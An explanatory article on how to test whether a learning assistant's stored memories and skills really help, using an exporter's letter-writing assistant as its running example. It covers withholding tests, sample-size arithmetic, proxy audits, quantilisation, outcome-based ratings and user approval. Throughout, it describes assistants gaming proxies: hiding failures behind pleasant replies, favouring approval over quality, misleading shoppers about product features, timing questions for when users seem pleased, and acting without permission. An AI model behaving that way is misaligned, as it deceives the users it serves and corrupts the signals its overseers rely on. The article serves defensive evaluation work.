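On two benchmarks of long conversations, the system didn't retrieve 54% and 67% of the memories that the questions required, so withholding couldn't measure their effect. Behnam and Wang therefore reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random. With two places, 90 questions and 32 memories, each memory is chosen five or six times. The resulting estimates ranked a required memory above an unneeded one 66% of the time, compared with 54% without the random choices and 50% for guessing. But no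 way of combining a memory's past effects predicted its value for new questions, so even a sound estimate is a weak reason to delete a memory permanently.

### Switching off everything the agent has learned

A simpler test removes the whole stored state. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets and revise their memory or skills after each of five practice tasks. They froze a copy of the stored state before the first task and after every update, then tested each copy on separate tasks that the agent couldn't learn from.

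They compared each learning agent with one that did the same practice tasks but stored nothing, which shows whether the method as a whole helped. They also ran the learning agent with its stored state switched off, which shows whether the improvement came from that state. The table gives results for four of the nine methods, in points on the benchmark's scale.

| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain under changed conditions | Effect of the stored state |
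| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | +0.01 |

When conditions changed, SkillOpt and SkillGrad did worse than the agent that stored nothing. Switching off what they had learned made almost no difference overall. Yet all four methods look successful if they are judged only on similar tasks.

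Testing after every update also revealed rare but large losses. After three unrelated practice tasks, SkillOpt scored lower on the kind of task it had learned first in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the agent that stored nothing. But in the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost 12.7 points on average, while the agent that stored nothing lost 7.5. No method was reliably better at replacing a rule that had stopped being true, so an exporter who switches from euros to dollars should check that the assistant has dropped the old rule.

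Switching off the whole state doesn't show which line of a profile is causing the problem. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same with-and-without comparison to different types of memory, but smaller parts usually have smaller effects, which are harder to measure.

### Eleven years of quotations

To detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the maker needs roughly this many tasks in each group:

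n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a real one. Suppose a new skill raises the success rate from 60% to 65%. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

The test needs 1,470 tasks with the skill and another 1,470 without it. An exporter who gives the assistant five tasks a week would need about eleven years to complete them, and by then the model, her products and probably her taste would have changed.

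Larger effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% takes about 79 tasks per group, or 32 weeks. At 20 tasks a month, a monthly success rate has a standard error of 11 points, so if an assistant kept every change that was followed by a better month, chance would mostly determine which changes it kept.

The assistant could instead replay old tasks, writing each letter once with the skill and once without it, so that differences between tasks no longer matter. If the skill turns a failure into a success on 7% of tasks and a success into a failure on 2%, about 280 tasks are enough to detect the improvement. That is just over a year of the exporter's work, and the assistant could replay it overnight.

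This figure assumes that the two versions rarely differ by chance. Suppose a skill has no effect and every attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time. If each version attempts each task once, 24% of the tasks will seem to improve and 24% will seem to get worse. Zhang warns against reading such counts as the share of tasks that a skill helps or harms. Repeating each task several times with each version reduces the problem. The assistant should also replay only tasks it didn't learn the skill from. Someone has to judge the new letters, since no buyer will answer them.

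A maker with 600 similar users could collect 3,000 tasks in a week by pooling their results. It would need more tasks if each user's tasks resemble one another. The pooled results would describe the average user, so they could hide harm to a minority, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

The remaining option is to ask the exporter why she rewrote a letter. One answer may reveal a fault that the assistant couldn't isolate from a hundred logged edits.

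### Auditing a small sample

All these experiments need a measure of success. If the system logs a user's silence as success, withholding a skill shows only the skill's effect on how often users stay silent. Someone has to check a random sample of tasks by a better standard.

Take the assistant whose failures became more pleasant, so that its log showed 89 successes in 100 tasks when it had solved only 60. A customs expert who checked random samples from both groups would find, on average, that the assistant had solved 64% of the logged successes and 27% of the logged failures. The corrected number is

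0.64 × 89 + 0.27 × 11 ≈ 60

If the expert checks 20 logged successes, the 64% has a standard error of 11 points, which falls to about 3 points with 200. The maker needs a new sample after each major update, since the old correction may no longer hold.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a similar method to compare five AI systems on 4,961 prompts. The reliable judgments cost 16 times as much as the cheap ones. By buying reliable judgments for 5% of the cases, they put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order at one fourteenth of the cost. The audit also correctly flagged that the calibration didn't hold for one system, which was included as an adversarial test.

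Calibration can't add information that a proxy score lacks. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes AI judges whose ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' own ratings. Recalibration removed almost all of the average error, but a constant that ignored the judge estimated the overall acceptance rate about as well. A proxy score that explains a share R² of the variation can, at best, reduce the standard error of an estimate from a small labelled sample to √(1 − R²) times its original size. For these judges, that is a reduction of at most 4.3%, equivalent to labelling 9% more answers. A usage log that has a correlation of 0.5 with the benefit to users could reduce the error by at most as much as labelling a third more answers.

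Between audits, the maker can watch a second measure that has no influence on the assistant, to catch the kind of split between two scores that Gao and colleagues found. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists separate evaluations and human judgments as such measures, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds adversarial prompts and safety tests. If the share of letters the exporter sends unedited rises from 60% to 75%, but the share that prompts buyers to ask about missing details rises from 10% to 20%, the letters have probably become shorter without improving.

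The two measures should have different sources of error. Edits and thumbs ratings both depend on what the exporter notices, so neither reveals a wrong customs code that the exporter misses. The second measure also becomes much less useful as a check once the maker uses it to choose between versions, because that choice then favors versions that score well on both.

### Optimising less

When a check reveals drift, the maker can select less strongly for the proxy. In training, designers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model's behaviour before this training:

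adjusted score = proxy score − β · distance from the reference

A larger penalty weight β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that such penalties keep the model near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable.

A designer can instead penalise uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before picking the best one. Suppose a familiar reminder scores 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one scores 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.30. With a multiple of 1, the scores become 0.75 and 0.60, so the assistant picks the familiar reminder. However, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much caution makes a system underrate good options and exclude them.

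Another option is to stop optimising the proxy early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxies in small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. At first, an agent can usually raise the proxy and the true reward together. Once it reaches a limit of what is possible in its world, it can raise the proxy further only by giving something up, and each change in behaviour raises the proxy by less.

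One early-stopping rule ends training when the proxy rises at less than sin θ times its maximum possible rate. The angle θ expresses how far the proxy could be from the true reward; at 0°, both rank all policies identically. If θ is 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half of the maximum. The rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

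The maker of a letter-writing assistant has no good estimate of θ, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. As a rule of thumb, though, a large change in behaviour for a tiny gain in the proxy is still a good reason to stop, as in the example of dividing ten minutes between wording and checking.

*Quantilisation* limits how strongly a system optimises the proxy when it chooses an action. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The system ranks the actions in a reference distribution by the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 10%, the exporter's assistant could write 200 reminders in her usual style, find the 20 with the fewest predicted edits, and use one of those at random.

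Quantilisation makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, so with q = 0.1 the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of a random draft. With the scoring program that gives a huge bonus to one draft in 1,000, quantilisation with q = 0.1 picks a draft with a faulty score about 1% of the time, and its letters are on average 1.74 standard deviations better than a random draft. That is far better than taking the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts. But taking the highest-scoring of 100 would average 2.27, so quantilisation produces worse letters when the optimisation pressure is moderate.

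Even a 1% risk per letter adds up. If each faulty letter loses a buyer, quantilisation has a 63% chance of losing at least one buyer over 100 letters, compared with about 10% for random drafts. MIRI notes that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the reference distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In all three tasks, quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations in the robot task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

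Penalties, early stopping and quantilisation mainly protect against extreme errors and do little about errors in ordinary behaviour. If the exporter's usual forms contain a wrong customs code, an assistant that stays close to those forms will repeat it.

### Quality before popularity

A threshold, like the one Han and colleagues suggested for hearts, can stop an assistant from trading quality for approval. The assistant that divides ten units of effort between solving the exporter's problem and pleasing her scores highest when it puts all ten into pleasing her. If the score counts only when at least eight units go into solving the problem, the assistant puts eight into solving it and two into pleasing her, and the benefit is 7 instead of −5.

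The threshold needs a measure of quality that the assistant can't easily fake, and it gives the assistant no reason to improve beyond the minimum. A threshold can also block good changes. Lin and colleagues tested rules that save an update only if it passes checks for improvement and against regressions. The rate of harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with the results on separate tasks only about 56% of the time, about the same as without the stricter rules, so the stricter rules helped mainly by letting fewer updates through.

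### Judging after the consequences

Users can give an honest rating too early, before they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a small shopping adviser, using a language model in place of human raters. For one version, the rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. Then 200 people used the advisers in ten shopping scenarios.

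| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Users rated both advisers about equally right after the conversation, so an A/B test based on those ratings would have missed a large difference in benefit.

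The method works because the adviser's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. Falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution no longer earns a better rating. This removes the reward for misleading people, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the adviser and simulator share. If both use the wrong customs code, for example, the exporter's goods would still clear customs in the simulation.

The study was also an easy case, because one fact determined whether a purchase was suitable and participants learned it within minutes. The exporter's assistant could wait for real outcomes before asking, but it would then learn more slowly and still have to separate the letter's effect from the effects of price and luck.

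### Asking, and using the answers

Direct questions take little of the user's time if the assistant asks few of them. If the exporter gives it five tasks a week and it asks about one in ten, she answers 26 questions a year. At 15 seconds each, that takes less than seven minutes. The software should pick the tasks at random, because an assistant that picked them itself could learn to ask only when she seemed pleased. A success rate based on 26 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it can reveal a serious problem but not a small one. It also can't reveal problems that she can't see.

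The maker can use her comments to decide what to measure. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns open-ended comments on an agent's work into metrics. A language model splits each comment into separate points and links each one to something the agent did. A second model groups similar actions, good and bad, into metrics with definitions and examples, and a judge model rates new work on each metric. "You used dollars again" and "too friendly for someone three months late" might become metrics for currency and tone towards late payers.

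The method checks its metrics by measuring *coverage*, the share of people's points that match a rating on some metric, and *redundancy*, the share of ratings that match nothing people mentioned. The best sets of metrics covered between 60% and 88% of people's points, depending on the type of task, and did less than 5 percentage points worse on comments that the method hadn't used. Human reviewers fully agreed with the models' work in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked, depending on the step.

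The metrics also helped an agent improve at a puzzle game. Before each of three stages, the team commented on 18 attempts and used the resulting metrics to revise the agent's instructions. The success rate, which the team did not optimise for directly, rose by about 20%, then dipped when the agent began to overthink.

Annotating 80 attempts at under five minutes each takes less than seven hours. That is reasonable for a company but a lot for one exporter, who would have to collect comments as she works. In most of the tests, five of the researchers wrote the comments, which may be clearer than those busy users would write. The metrics miss whatever people don't notice, and they become proxies themselves once the agent optimises for them.

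### Who approves a change?

User confirmation, as in EvoAgent, is the most direct protection against drift in the stored state. The exporter can reject a profile entry that wrongly lists dollars as her preferred currency before it affects any quotations. She is also the best judge of entries about her own aims.

Approval can become a habit, which makes it a weaker safeguard. Suppose the assistant proposes 20 changes a month, one of them harmful. If the exporter spends three minutes on each, or an hour a month, and catches 80% of the harmful ones, two or three a year get through. If she glances at each for ten seconds and catches only 10%, about eleven a year get through. After months of harmless proposals, she may well think a glance is enough.

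The maker can help the user review changes carefully by asking her only about those that affect money, recipients or permissions, and by showing her an old letter as the assistant would write it before and after the change. Minor changes could take effect at once if she can undo them. The assistant shouldn't count approval as a success, or it will learn to write proposals that look harmless.

Even careful reading misses some faults, such as the one in the skills about reply format that led an agent to act without permission. Replaying old tasks is a better safeguard against such faults than a confirmation button.

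The table matches the main signals with checks and remedies for an assistant like the exporter's.

| Signal | Likely distortion | Check | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage count | Habit, loose matching and repeated attempts raise it. | Withhold the skill at random, or replay old tasks without it. | Rank skills by their measured effect, and keep useful skills that are rarely needed. |
| Logged success rate | Silence and polite thanks hide failures. | Have an expert audit a random sample. | Recalibrate the rate, and wait for outcomes before labelling attempts. |
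| Thumbs ratings and thanks | Agreeable answers beat honest ones. | Compare them with a measure that doesn't depend on approval. | Count approval only above a quality threshold, and ask again after the outcome. |
| Unedited drafts | Vague drafts leave little to edit, and the user may stop checking. | Count the questions and complaints that come back from buyers. | Limit the optimisation, and ask specific questions about random drafts. |
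| Profile update size | Repeated entries and the assistant's own mistakes count as learning. | Replay old tasks with the profile switched off. | Reward better predictions instead of larger updates, and have the user confirm important changes. |
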